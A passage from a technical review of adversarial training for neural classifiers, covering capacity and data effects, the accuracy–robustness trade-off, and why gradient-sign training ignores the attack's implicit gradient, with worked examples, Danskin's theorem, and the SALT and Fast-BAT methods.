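One explanation for these mixed results is that the budget is too large for the distance between classes. In the extreme case, shown by logistic regression, the budget is so large that the best model gives the same output for every input. In an experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, MNIST networks tolerated a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), while CIFAR-10 networks lost accuracy at 2/255. The explanation is plausible if digits in nearly pure black and white are further apart than photographs of cats and dogs. But the experiment did not measure the distance between classes, so it does not establish why the datasets tolerate different budgets.

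Capacity clearly matters when the network is very small. Mądry and colleagues built a convolutional network for MNIST with two filters in its first layer and four in its second. It learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but when they trained it against a multi-step attack with ε = 0.3, it gave the same answer for every image. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each example on the correct side can be much more complicated than one that only separates the examples, and this network could not represent such a boundary. The training loss under attack fell as they repeatedly doubled the network's size.

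More capacity did not remove the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where their wide network still fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues' deeper network lost slightly less accuracy than their shallower one, and larger EfficientNets did best with stronger attacks. The larger network in the 2014 experiments also gained more from adversarial training than the smaller one. But it had overfitted more without adversarial training, so overfitting could explain its result equally well.

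### Amount of data

Kurakin and colleagues proposed the overfitting explanation. A regulariser narrows the gap between training error and test error, but can also raise training error. With few labelled examples, the gap is wide, and narrowing it lowers test error. ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their training images, so there was less overfitting to correct, and the rise in training error outweighed the benefit.

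Tsipras and colleagues tested this most directly by varying the number of training examples. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. The advantage shrank as they added data, and eventually ordinary training did better. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet, possibly because ignoring small pixel changes matters less for those tasks.

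Adversarial training does not always help when data is scarce. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) proves that, with few examples relative to the number of input dimensions, it can increase even the error under attack when the attacks target the part of the input that carries information about the class. The classifier puts so much weight on features the attack cannot overturn, even ones of little use, that they outweigh the useful information in the others.

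More data can also help adversarial training. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites methods that use extra unlabelled images to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. This is consistent with the experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, because extra data can improve an adversarially trained network but improve an ordinary one more.

### Useful but fragile features

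Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable even with unlimited data and capacity. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for an artificial problem with two equally likely labels, y = 1 and y = −1. One feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the d other features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But averaging them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. The sign of the average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

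The theorem shows that any classifier for this problem with clean error e has a robust accuracy of at most 0.95e/0.05, or 19e, against this attacker. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. One that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures, and Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier (a support vector machine) leads to this solution. It loses more than four points of clean accuracy because it ignores the weak features, which are informative but easy for the attacker to reverse. The L1 gradient penalty also tends to sacrifice clean accuracy in this way.

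Linear classifiers trained to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST showed a similar pattern. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, and the adversarially trained one gave them none. Restricting a classifier to the pixels most closely related to the label also made it robust, without adversarial training. Adding the weaker pixels back raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. This is good evidence that fragile features cause the trade-off in a linear model.

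Image recognition in general may not have this structure. People recognise objects without being misled by such small changes, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites theoretical work that casts doubt on whether the trade-off is inherent. But Tsipras and colleagues say that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier is possible, existing networks may depend on such features and would lose accuracy without them.

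## What gradient descent misses when the sign has no useful derivative

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the sign function's derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent does not let the model anticipate how the adversary will react when the parameters change. They also tried attacks with a usable derivative, based on small rotations of the input or on adding a scaled gradient. Training could then take the adversary's reaction into account, but it regularised the network much less, perhaps because such examples are easier to resist. Because the attack and its derivative changed together, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing derivative. That effect is clearer from calculus, which shows that the first-order penalty is unchanged and that what training loses depends on curvature.

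### Two parts of the derivative

Write δ(θ) for the perturbation that the attack produces at parameters θ. Changing θ affects the attacked loss directly and also by moving δ. By the chain rule, the total derivative of L(θ, x + δ(θ), y) with respect to θ is

∇_θL + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ∇ₓL, with both gradients taken at the attacked point x + δ.

The first term is the parameter gradient with δ held fixed, which is what gradient-sign training computes. In the second term, dδ/dθ is the implicit gradient, a matrix that describes how each coordinate of δ changes with each parameter. Multiplying it by the input gradient at the attacked point gives the part of the loss gradient that comes from the adversary changing δ in response to the parameters.

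In *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use this split to analyse single-step training. With the sign step, they set the implicit gradient to zero because the sign's derivative is zero almost everywhere. A random starting point inside the box does not change this, since it does not depend on θ. They add that after such approximations it is unclear whether training sufficiently reduces the loss it is meant to minimise.

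For most parameter values, though, setting this term to zero is exact. If no coordinate of g is zero and g varies continuously with θ, a small enough change in θ leaves every sign unchanged. The attack then stays at the same corner of the box, so the parameter gradient at fixed δ is the exact derivative of the attacked loss. This can fail only where a coordinate of g changes sign.

### Why the penalty survives

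Holding δ fixed might seem to discard the gradient penalty, since the penalty depends on g and training never differentiates the attack. But the parameter gradient at the attacked point already contains it. With s = sign(g), a first-order expansion in ε gives

∇_θL(θ, x + εs, y) ≈ ∇_θL(θ, x, y) + ε(s₁∇_θg₁ + … + sₙ∇_θgₙ).

Each |gᵢ| equals sᵢgᵢ, so the sum in brackets is the parameter gradient of ‖g‖₁. Training therefore follows the gradient of L + ε‖g‖₁ to first order. Like Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference method, it does so without double backpropagation.

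So gradient descent accounts for how each |gᵢ| grows or shrinks as the parameters change, and misses only what happens when a gᵢ crosses zero.

### Three attacks with the perturbation held fixed

Treating δ as a constant during training changes the penalty for some attacks. The table compares three steps, where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of g. The last column gives the penalty whose gradient training follows when δ is held constant.

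| Perturbation | Attacked loss, to first order | Penalty that training follows |
|---|---|---|
| ε·sign(g) | L + ε‖g‖₁ | ε‖g‖₁ |
| Normalised gradient, εg/‖g‖₂ | L + ε‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ |
| Unnormalised gradient, εg | L + ε‖g‖₂² | (ε/2)‖g‖₂² |

The normalised step has a non-zero implicit gradient, but ignoring it makes no difference to first order. As θ changes, δ moves on a sphere of radius ε, so its movement is always at right angles to δ. Since δ points in the same direction as g, this movement leaves g·δ unchanged to first order.

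The same holds for a whole family of attacks. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derive the best first-order perturbation for a budget in any of the usual norms, and the sign step and the normalised gradient are two members. Each member maximises g·δ over a set that does not depend on θ. At such a maximum, no small permitted movement of δ changes g·δ to first order, so the adversary's reaction adds nothing. (Danskin's theorem extends this reasoning to the exact inner maximisation.)

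The unnormalised step is different because its length depends on g. For a single input u with loss θu, at the data point u = 0 with θ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the step is δ = 0.1θ = 0.05. The attacked loss is 0.1θ², whose derivative with respect to θ is 0.1. With δ held fixed at 0.05, the computed derivative is only 0.05. It includes the larger effect of a given perturbation as θ grows but omits the growth of the perturbation itself, so training uses only half of the penalty's gradient.

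The half that remains is the gradient of (ε/2)‖g‖₂². In Finlay and Oberman's model, this quantity is the net gain of an attacker who has no fixed limit on perturbation size but is penalised more for larger perturbations. To first order, doubling the step size restores the missing half without differentiating the attack.

In practice, an unnormalised step also has to be clipped to stay inside the box. Zhang and colleagues derived the implicit gradient for such a step, and it is zero for every clipped coordinate, as it is under the sign attack. Only the coordinates still inside the box lose half of their regularising gradient when training ignores the implicit gradient.

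The normalised step also loses information at second order. If the loss is curved, its slope at the attacked point no longer lines up with δ, so moving δ around the sphere changes the loss. The neglected term is proportional to ε² and to the curvature, and it varies smoothly with θ. For the sign attack, the information lost is concentrated at the parameter values where coordinates change sign.

### The jump when a coordinate changes sign

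Suppose a small change in θ takes gᵢ from just below zero to just above it, while the other coordinates keep their signs. The attack's i-th coordinate then moves from −ε to +ε. The second-order expansion of the loss around x, L + g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, shows the effect. At the crossing, gᵢ is zero, so the first-order term for coordinate i contributes nothing. The diagonal term Hᵢᵢδᵢ² is the same for both signs. Only the products of δᵢ with the other coordinates change, and the attacked loss jumps by about

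2ε² × Σⱼ Hᵢⱼsⱼ, summed over j ≠ i.

If gᵢ crosses in the other direction, the jump has the opposite sign. For a linear loss every Hᵢⱼ is zero, and so is the jump. Otherwise it grows with the curvature that couples coordinate i to the rest of the attack, and halving the budget cuts it to a quarter. (In a ReLU network, gᵢ can also skip past zero when a unit switches on or off at x. The jump can then be proportional to ε, because the kink gives the loss different slopes on its two sides.)

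The sum, c, also shows where the sign attack goes wrong. With the other coordinates already at their attacked values, switching coordinate i from −ε to +ε changes the loss by 2ε(gᵢ + εc). The attack uses only gᵢ, so it makes the wrong choice when gᵢ lies between −εc and zero, because gᵢ and gᵢ + εc then have opposite signs. The resulting shortfall in loss is largest at gᵢ = 0, where it equals the jump.

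*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) compares how far the attacked input can move when the weights change. For a linear classifier with a Euclidean budget of ε, changing the weights by a distance t moves the attacked input by at most εt divided by the smallest length allowed for the weights. With a max-norm budget of ε, the attacked input doesn't move while every weight keeps its sign, but an arbitrarily small change that takes one weight across zero moves it by 2ε.

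The closed form for logistic regression shows that the linear model's attacked loss is continuous when a weight crosses zero, though they describe it as discontinuous. Moving an input coordinate by 2ε doesn't change the loss when that coordinate's weight is zero, so only the slope jumps.

Golgooni and colleagues write the sign's derivative at zero as a Dirac delta, an infinitely tall and narrow spike with a finite area. They conclude that a network near an optimum may receive an enormous weight update when an entry of g reaches zero. The area of the spike is the finite jump in the loss, and the optimiser never receives the spike because software returns zero for the sign's derivative.

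The optimiser does receive an abrupt change of about 2ε∇_θgᵢ in the parameter gradient. In a CIFAR-10 network, Golgooni and colleagues observed unusually large weight changes in three convolutional filters during the epoch when robustness collapsed. As with the jump in the perturbations, the timing doesn't show which came first.

### An example with two inputs

An invented loss function with one parameter and two inputs shows both the wrong corner and the jump:

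L = θu₁ + u₂ + 2u₁u₂, with the data point at u = (0, 0) and ε = 0.1.

The input gradient at the data point is (θ, 1), so the attack always sets u₂ to 0.1, and sets u₁ to 0.1 if θ is positive and to −0.1 if θ is negative. Only the last term contributes curvature, with H₁₂ = 2. Since the loss is linear in each input separately, the worst perturbation is always at a corner of the box.

At θ = −0.05, the attack goes to (−0.1, 0.1), where the loss is 0.005 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.085. The worst corner is (0.1, 0.1), with a loss of −0.005 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.115. With the attacked point held fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to θ is u₁. It is −0.1 at the corner the attack finds and +0.1 at the worst corner, so gradient descent steps computed at these corners would move θ in opposite directions.

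| θ | Loss under sign attack | Loss at worst corner | θ-derivative, sign attack | θ-derivative, worst corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.110 | 0.110 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.090 | 0.110 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| −0.05 | 0.085 | 0.115 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Just below 0 | 0.080 | 0.120 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Just above 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.130 | 0.130 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Gradient descent on the worst-corner loss takes θ to −0.2, where the two corners tie and the worst-case loss reaches its minimum of 0.10. Sign training instead moves θ to 0 from either side, where its objective jumps from 0.08 to 0.12, matching the formula (2 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.04). As θ moves from −0.2 to 0, the sign-training objective falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while the worst-case loss rises from 0.10 to 0.12.

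θ moves away from −0.2 because the attack moves to the wrong corner. The slope in u₁ is θ at the data point, but it becomes θ + 0.2 once u₂ has moved to 0.1. When θ is between −0.2 and 0, these two slopes have opposite signs, and the attack uses the sign of the slope at the data point.

The linear approximation causes this failure. Differentiating the sign would not help, because the implicit gradient is zero throughout that interval. An explicit gradient penalty would fail in the same way, even if double backpropagation computed every derivative exactly, because the penalised loss here is 0.1 + 0.1|θ|, which also has its minimum at θ = 0. A multi-step attack solves the problem because it recomputes the slope in u₁ after u₂ has moved. At θ = −0.05, steps of 0.05 take it through (−0.05, 0.05), (0, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.1) to the worst corner.

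The jump can also make an update raise the attacked loss when the computed derivative predicts a fall. Suppose θ is −0.005 and the next update raises it by 0.01. The predicted change in the loss is a fall of 0.001, but the loss rises by 0.04, from 0.0805 to 0.1205, because the attack switches corners, which no derivative at −0.005 can predict.

With only this one data point, accounting for the jump would not make the model robust. An optimiser that did so would stop just below zero, where the attacked loss is lowest, at 0.08, because the attack still goes to the wrong corner. The worst-case loss there is still 0.12.

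The exact worst-case loss has kinks but no jumps, because the maximum of a continuous function over a fixed box varies continuously with θ. So if the attacked loss jumps as θ changes, then on the side with the lower value the attack must have chosen a corner of the box that isn't the worst perturbation.

The reverse is not true, as an example in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows. A one-unit ReLU network with input u has the loss max(θu, 0)², the data point is u = 0, and the perturbation budget is 1. At θ = 1 the worst perturbation moves u to 1, but the gradient at the data point is zero. An attack that leaves u at 0 gives a parameter gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed. The sign attack does this for every θ, because sign(0) = 0. Its objective is therefore zero everywhere, with no jumps, while the worst-case loss is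 θ².

### What the jumps add up to over a dataset

A single jump is usually tiny in an image classifier. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where negative curvature cancelled a penalty of 0.3 (ε = 0.03, sᵀHs ≈ −667), the effect is spread over 3,072 coordinates, so one coordinate changing sign typically alters the loss by about 0.0004. But 50,000 training images have more than 150 million coordinates, and each changes sign at its own parameter value. Averaged over the dataset, the jumps form a smooth slope that the computed gradient omits.

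Extending the two-input example from one data point to many shows the effect. Each point has loss (θ + a)u₁ + u₂ + 2u₁u₂, where the values of a are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. Each point's attack then switches corners at its own threshold, θ = −a.

| θ | Average loss under sign attack | Average worst-case loss | Average computed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.108 | 0.115 | −0.067 |
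| 0 | 0.115 | 0.122 | 0 |

Both averages have their minimum at θ = −0.2. However, the computed derivative there is −0.067, so gradient descent moves θ up to 0 and raises the training loss. The −0.067 is an average over the points, five-sixths of which have a derivative of −0.1 and one-sixth +0.1. As θ increases, points also switch corners at a rate of 1/0.6 of the dataset per unit of θ, and each switch adds 0.04 to that point's loss. The computed derivative omits the slope this switching contributes, which is +0.067 and would exactly cancel it.

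Zhang and colleagues' doubt is therefore justified when there are many examples. Each example's derivative is exact away from its own jump, but averaging these derivatives does not give the derivative of the average loss. A random start inside the box has a similar effect even with a single example, because the value of θ at which a coordinate changes sign then depends on the start.

The missing slope is still a second-order effect. In this example, halving the budget halves the pull of the gradient penalty, but it cuts the missing slope to a quarter. It also cuts the average gap between the sign attack and the worst corner to an eighth, because fewer points are on the wrong corner and each falls short by less. So as the budget shrinks, the error in the sign attack's estimate of the worst case shrinks faster than the error in its computed gradient.

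Estimating the missing slope requires information from more than one parameter value. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) runs the attack at different parameter values and uses finite differences of the resulting perturbations. Finding the correct corner makes the estimate unnecessary, because the jumps then disappear and holding δ fixed is enough.

### Kinks without jumps

In logistic regression the attacked loss has kinks but no jumps, yet the 2014 remark still applies, because the attack on an input coordinate reverses when its weight crosses zero. Suppose an input has value 0.1 and label 1, ε is 0.25 and the logistic factor σ(−m′) is 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is +0.075 if the weight is positive and −0.175 if it is negative. The loss is lowest when the weight is zero, but with a step size of 1, a weight of 0.01 moves to −0.065, then to 0.11,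 and keeps moving back and forth around zero. Each slope is correct for the current weight, but the attack has often reversed by the next step.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, show that this can seriously slow training. For any number of steps T above a threshold that depends on the budget, they construct a one-example dataset on which the attacked loss after T steps is still above a fixed level, whatever constant step size is used. The example has one large coordinate and 16T⁴ tiny ones, each smaller than the budget. The weights on the tiny coordinates should be zero, but they oscillate, and their combined effect outweighs the progress on the large coordinate. If training continues indefinitely, the loss rises infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression on separable data the loss falls steadily after an initial period.

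This is a worst case, since the number of coordinates must grow enormously with T. Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent with a constant step size still drives the attacked loss towards zero on any fixed dataset that a linear model can separate under attack. The weights also converge to the direction with the largest margin under attack, measured by Euclidean distance. Kinks can therefore slow convergence greatly without changing the final solution.

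They also looked for evidence of the attack's reaction in deep networks. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 with the gradient-sign attack and measured sharpness, the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction of parameter space. In ordinary training, sharpness usually rises and then hovers around 2 divided by the step size. With the attack, it rose and then oscillated with a downward trend. Small random perturbations that changed at every step reproduced the ordinary pattern, so a changing training set is not enough to explain the difference. But they held the attacked images fixed when computing sharpness, which is standard because differentiating through the attack takes too much computation. The measurement therefore leaves out the sign changes and cannot show whether they cause the trend.

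### Smoother objectives and measured curvature

Kanai and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with EntropySGD, an existing optimiser that smooths the attacked loss by averaging over nearby parameter values. They proved that the smoothed objective has a smoothly varying gradient even when the original loss does not. In training with a ten-step attack at 8/255, EntropySGD raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.2%, and a larger network's from 51.9% to 53.3%.

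The gains are consistent with the theory but do not confirm that jumps or kinks hindered training. EntropySGD also favours flat regions of parameter space, which can improve accuracy on new data for other reasons. It reduced overfitting in the same experiments, with lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy under attack.

How much gradient-sign training loses in practice depends mainly on how curved the loss is inside the box. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked this curvature during single-step training. One of its measures, gradient alignment, compares the directions of input gradients at different points in the box. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and near 0 if the gradients are almost perpendicular.

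Alignment was about 0.95 for much of the training run, and the average loss under a multi-step attack was never more than 1.05 times the loss under the single-step attack. Choosing the wrong corner of the box therefore lowered the single-step attack's loss only slightly on average, although this ratio does not directly measure the slope missing from the computed gradient. Around epoch 23, alignment fell to 0.05 within one epoch and robustness to the multi-step attack collapsed. When gradients change this much across the box, the sign of a gradient coordinate at x gives little information about that coordinate's effect at the attacked point, and the first-order argument for holding δ fixed no longer applies.

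## Whether training should differentiate through the attack

Gradient-sign training omits the implicit gradient because the sign function has no useful derivative. Some other attacks do have one, so training against them could include this term. The main argument against including it is that it contributes nothing if the attack finds the worst perturbation, but practical attacks rarely do, which is the argument for including it.

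### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives the derivative of a maximum. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the box. The theorem requires the set of allowed perturbations to be compact, as the box is. It also requires the loss to be differentiable in θ for every δ, with a parameter gradient that varies continuously with θ and δ together. Under these conditions φ has a slope in every direction h,

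φ′(θ, h) = max of h·∇_θL(θ, x + δ*, y),

where δ* runs over all the perturbations that attain the worst-case loss. If there is only one such maximiser, φ is differentiable, and its gradient is the ordinary parameter gradient with the perturbation held fixed at δ*.

The implicit gradient is zero at the worst perturbation. If a coordinate of that perturbation lies strictly inside the box, the loss must have zero slope in that coordinate, so moving it slightly does not change the loss to first order. If the loss has a nonzero slope in a coordinate, that coordinate must be at the edge of the box, and it stays there when θ changes slightly.

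The invented loss L = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1, shows both cases. At θ = 0.5, the worst δ is 0.5, inside the interval. The worst-case loss near there is θ²/2, and its derivative with respect to θ is 0.5, the same as when δ is held fixed at 0.5. At θ = 2, the worst δ is 1, at the edge. The worst-case loss near there is θ − 0.5, and its derivative is 1, the same as when δ is held fixed at 1.

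Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify training on the result of a multi-step attack as if it were a fixed input. They acknowledged that its conditions do not hold exactly, because ReLU and max-pooling units put kinks in the loss and the attack finds only approximate maximisers. They argued that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one. For attacks that find only a local maximum, they applied the theorem to a smaller part of the box where that maximum is the highest point. An update then lowers the worst-case loss within that part, but the loss elsewhere in the box may rise.

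Their stronger evidence comes from experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the loss under attack fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack, but notes that training gives good robustness in practice, at least to the kind of perturbation used in training. Liang and colleagues, however, warn that the computed direction can mislead when the attack ends far from the maximum. People usually stop the attack early, they add, and the gradient-sign attack stops after a single step.

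### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary that, when there are several maximisers, the gradient at any one of them gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided it is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* with a counterexample that holds however small the learning rate is.

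Lecture slides by Cevher, one of the paper's co-authors, titled *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a very simple version. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a derivative of 1 with respect to θ, so gradient descent lowers θ. But the worst-case loss is |θ|, which rises.

In that example, θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no update could have lowered the loss. With a second parameter, an update can raise the loss even when a different update would lower it. Suppose L = 2θ₁δ + θ₂, so that the worst-case loss is 2|θ₁| + θ₂, and start from θ = (0, 1), where the worst-case loss is 1. The gradient at δ = 1 is (2, 1). An update with learning rate t leads to (−2t, 1 − t), where the worst-case loss is 1 + 3t, which is greater than 1 for every positive t. Lowering θ₂ alone would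 have reduced the loss.

The mistake in the original proof is to infer that moving against the gradient lowers the worst-case loss because moving along it raises the loss. This is true for a smooth function but not at a kink, where the loss can rise in both directions. In the example, φ has a slope of 5 along (2, 1) and of 3 along (−2, −1).

Exact ties that produce a kink are rare, since φ is differentiable at almost every θ under the theorem's conditions. Wherever φ is differentiable, its gradient equals the loss gradient at any maximiser. Mądry and colleagues gave the same measure-zero argument for ReLUs. The argument is limited because training takes steps of finite size and can jump across a nearby kink. If θ₁ starts at 0.01 in the example, a step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the worst-case loss by 0.01, but a step with a learning rate of 0.02 raises it by 0.02.

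Near-ties seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues ran the multi-step attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses were tightly concentrated, but the perturbations were nearly as far apart as random points in the box, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. Cevher presents similar measurements as evidence that the worst perturbation is typically not unique. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that making a network less sensitive to one adversarial example does not guarantee that it becomes less sensitive to the others.

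However, a near-tie causes trouble only if the parameter gradients at the tied perturbations conflict. In the example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), whose dot product is negative. If the gradients at all the tied perturbations had pointed in similar directions, a descent step using any one of them would have lowered the worst-case loss. The loss under attack falls steadily in standard training, which suggests that severe conflicts are not typical there, although measuring the angles between these gradients would test this more directly.

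Ties between maximisers also do less damage when the loss is convex in the parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a form of Danskin's theorem for this case, which shows that the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the parameters closer to the minimum, even if that step raises the loss. The convex case includes logistic regression but not deep networks.

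### Using several maximisers

Danskin's formula also shows how to find the direction that lowers the worst-case loss fastest. This direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of the gradients at the maximisers, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, provided that average is not zero. In the two-parameter example the shortest average is (0, 1), so the update lowers θ₂ and leaves θ₁ unchanged.

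Latorre and colleagues used this idea to build a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The set of maximisers can be infinite, so an implementation has to use a finite sample. On CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than standard multi-step training and raised robustness faster in the early stages. These results are for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation.

On networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which are far more common, standard multi-step training still did better. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this. Both components violate its assumptions, since ReLUs make the loss non-smooth and batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of the others in its batch. So the counterexample refutes a proof, but there is little evidence that ties are what limits adversarial training in practice.

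DDi is a reason to consider more perturbations for each example, but it doesn't support differentiating through the attack, because it holds every perturbation fixed when it computes the gradients.

### What the implicit gradient adds when the attack is inexact

The earlier loss θδ − δ²/2 shows how the implicit gradient can help. Suppose θ is between 0 and 1 and the attack goes a fraction k of the way to the worst perturbation, so that δ = kθ. The derivative of the worst-case loss is θ. Holding δ fixed gives kθ, while differentiating through the attack gives (2k − k²)θ. If the attack goes 90% of the way, the derivative is 10% too small with δ held fixed and 1% too small when differentiating through the attack. At k = 0.5 the errors are 50% and 25%.

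This works because the loss is flat near an interior maximum. A small error in the perturbation has only a second-order effect on the loss, so the attacked loss and its full derivative stay close to their worst-case values, while the fixed-perturbation derivative has a first-order error. The implicit gradient therefore works best when the attack stops slightly short of a smooth maximum.

The gradient-sign attack often fails differently, by moving the input to the wrong corner of the box. Differentiating through the attack does not correct this, as the earlier two-input example showed.

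Differentiating through an attack can also do harm. It gives the correct gradient of the loss under that attack, but training can lower this loss by making the attack produce less effective perturbations. If the perturbation is held fixed, the gradient does not directly push the network towards this, although training can still weaken the attack by accident.

### The differentiable attacks of 2014

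Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that their differentiable attacks had a weaker regularising effect on the network because such examples are "not as difficult to solve". They didn't report the accuracy from these training runs, the rotation angle or the scale of the gradient. Rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient did reliably make ordinary networks err. But a first-order calculation supports the view that the perturbations, rather than their derivatives, caused the weaker effect.

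Turning an input x by a small angle a moves it a distance of about a times its Euclidean length, perpendicular to x. The first-order gain in loss is this distance times the length of the component of g perpendicular to x. Since the distance does not depend on the parameters, the implicit gradient contributes nothing to first order, as with a normalised gradient step.

When the attack is the gradient multiplied by a fixed scale, including the implicit gradient only doubles the strength of the penalty. Including it should therefore have made regularisation somewhat stronger or left it unchanged, but in the experiment regularisation was much weaker.

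A small rotation moves an image much less than the sign attack can. An MNIST image has a Euclidean length of about 9, so rotating it as a vector by 0.1 radians (about six degrees) moves it by about 0.9, while the sign attack with ε = 0.25 can move it by 7. A rotation also doesn't use the component of the gradient along x.

The scaled gradient is weaker for a different reason if it has to respect the same max norm. When the 784 gradient entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, scaling the gradient so that its largest entry has size ε gives a little over a third of the sign attack's first-order gain. If the gradient is instead multiplied by a fixed constant, the attack shrinks along with the gradient. Halving every entry of g then halves the sign attack's gain but cuts the scaled-gradient attack's gain to a quarter, so the scaled-gradient attack's effect on training fades quickly as the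 network improves.

Their explanation is therefore plausible, and the trial is not evidence that differentiating through an attack is harmful. A proper test would train two networks on the same differentiable attack and include the implicit gradient in only one.

### Unrolled attacks on language models

*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) did include the implicit gradient, in a method called SALT. In a Stackelberg game, a model from economics, a leader moves first and chooses its move by working out how a follower will respond. In SALT the leader is the training of the network and the follower is the attack, so an update takes into account how the perturbation will change with the parameters.

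The purpose was to improve accuracy on ordinary text, with robustness secondary. Words are discrete, so the attack perturbs their embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the network. The training objective is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how much the perturbation changes the network's predictions. For classification and translation, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

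Each training step unrolls the attack, which means that it treats the attack's steps as part of the network's computation:

1. Start from a small random perturbation. (At exactly zero the divergence has zero gradient, so the attack could not move.)
2. Move the perturbation along the gradient of the divergence, without taking the sign, and project it back into the allowed region.
3. Compute how this move depends on the parameters, both directly and through the earlier moves.
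4. After K moves, combine this dependence with the ordinary parameter gradient by the chain rule, and update the parameters.

The third operation needs second derivatives only as matrix-vector products. Finite differences estimate each product with two extra backward passes, without forming the matrix. One or two attack steps were enough in the experiments.

SMART, an existing method, uses the same kind of penalty but holds the perturbation fixed. The translation columns below give BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base, a pretrained language model, on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

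| Training | English to Vietnamese | German to English | French to English | English to German | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 81.5 |
| SMART | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 29.1 | 83.8 |
| SALT | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 29.6 | 84.5 |

SALT led SMART by 1.3 points on two of the three small translation datasets, 0.8 on the third, and 0.5 on English to German, which has about 4.5 million training examples. On GLUE, SALT with BERT-base also beat ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-large, which averaged 84.0 with three times as many parameters.

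The comparison with SMART doesn't isolate the effect of the implicit gradient. SMART also uses a proximal method, which limits how far each update can move the network, and its GLUE scores come from an earlier paper instead of a new run. The translation results don't rely on reused scores, since Zuo and colleagues reimplemented every baseline and averaged three runs on the small datasets.

SALT also had lower training and validation loss than SMART on two GLUE tasks. When the researchers raised the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.5 on German-to-English translation, SMART's score fell steadily while SALT's hardly changed. Both results would be expected if the implicit gradient lets training soften the attack. Zuo and colleagues see a softer attack as an advantage, because overly strong perturbations stop a model from fitting ordinary text.

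The same effect could be a drawback for robustness. SALT raised development-set accuracy on Adversarial NLI, a set of questions that people wrote to mislead language models, from SMART's 47.8% to 49.3%. But those questions are natural sentences, not perturbations optimised against the trained network, so testing on them would not detect a model that had only learned to misdirect gradient attacks.

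### Fast-BAT and its closed-form derivative

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to robust image classification. They treat training as a bi-level problem, in which the trainer's objective depends on the solution to the attacker's optimisation problem. Ordinary single-step training fits this form, but the sign function makes its implicit gradient zero, so their method, Fast-BAT, removes the sign.

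Starting from a perturbation z, the new attack maximises

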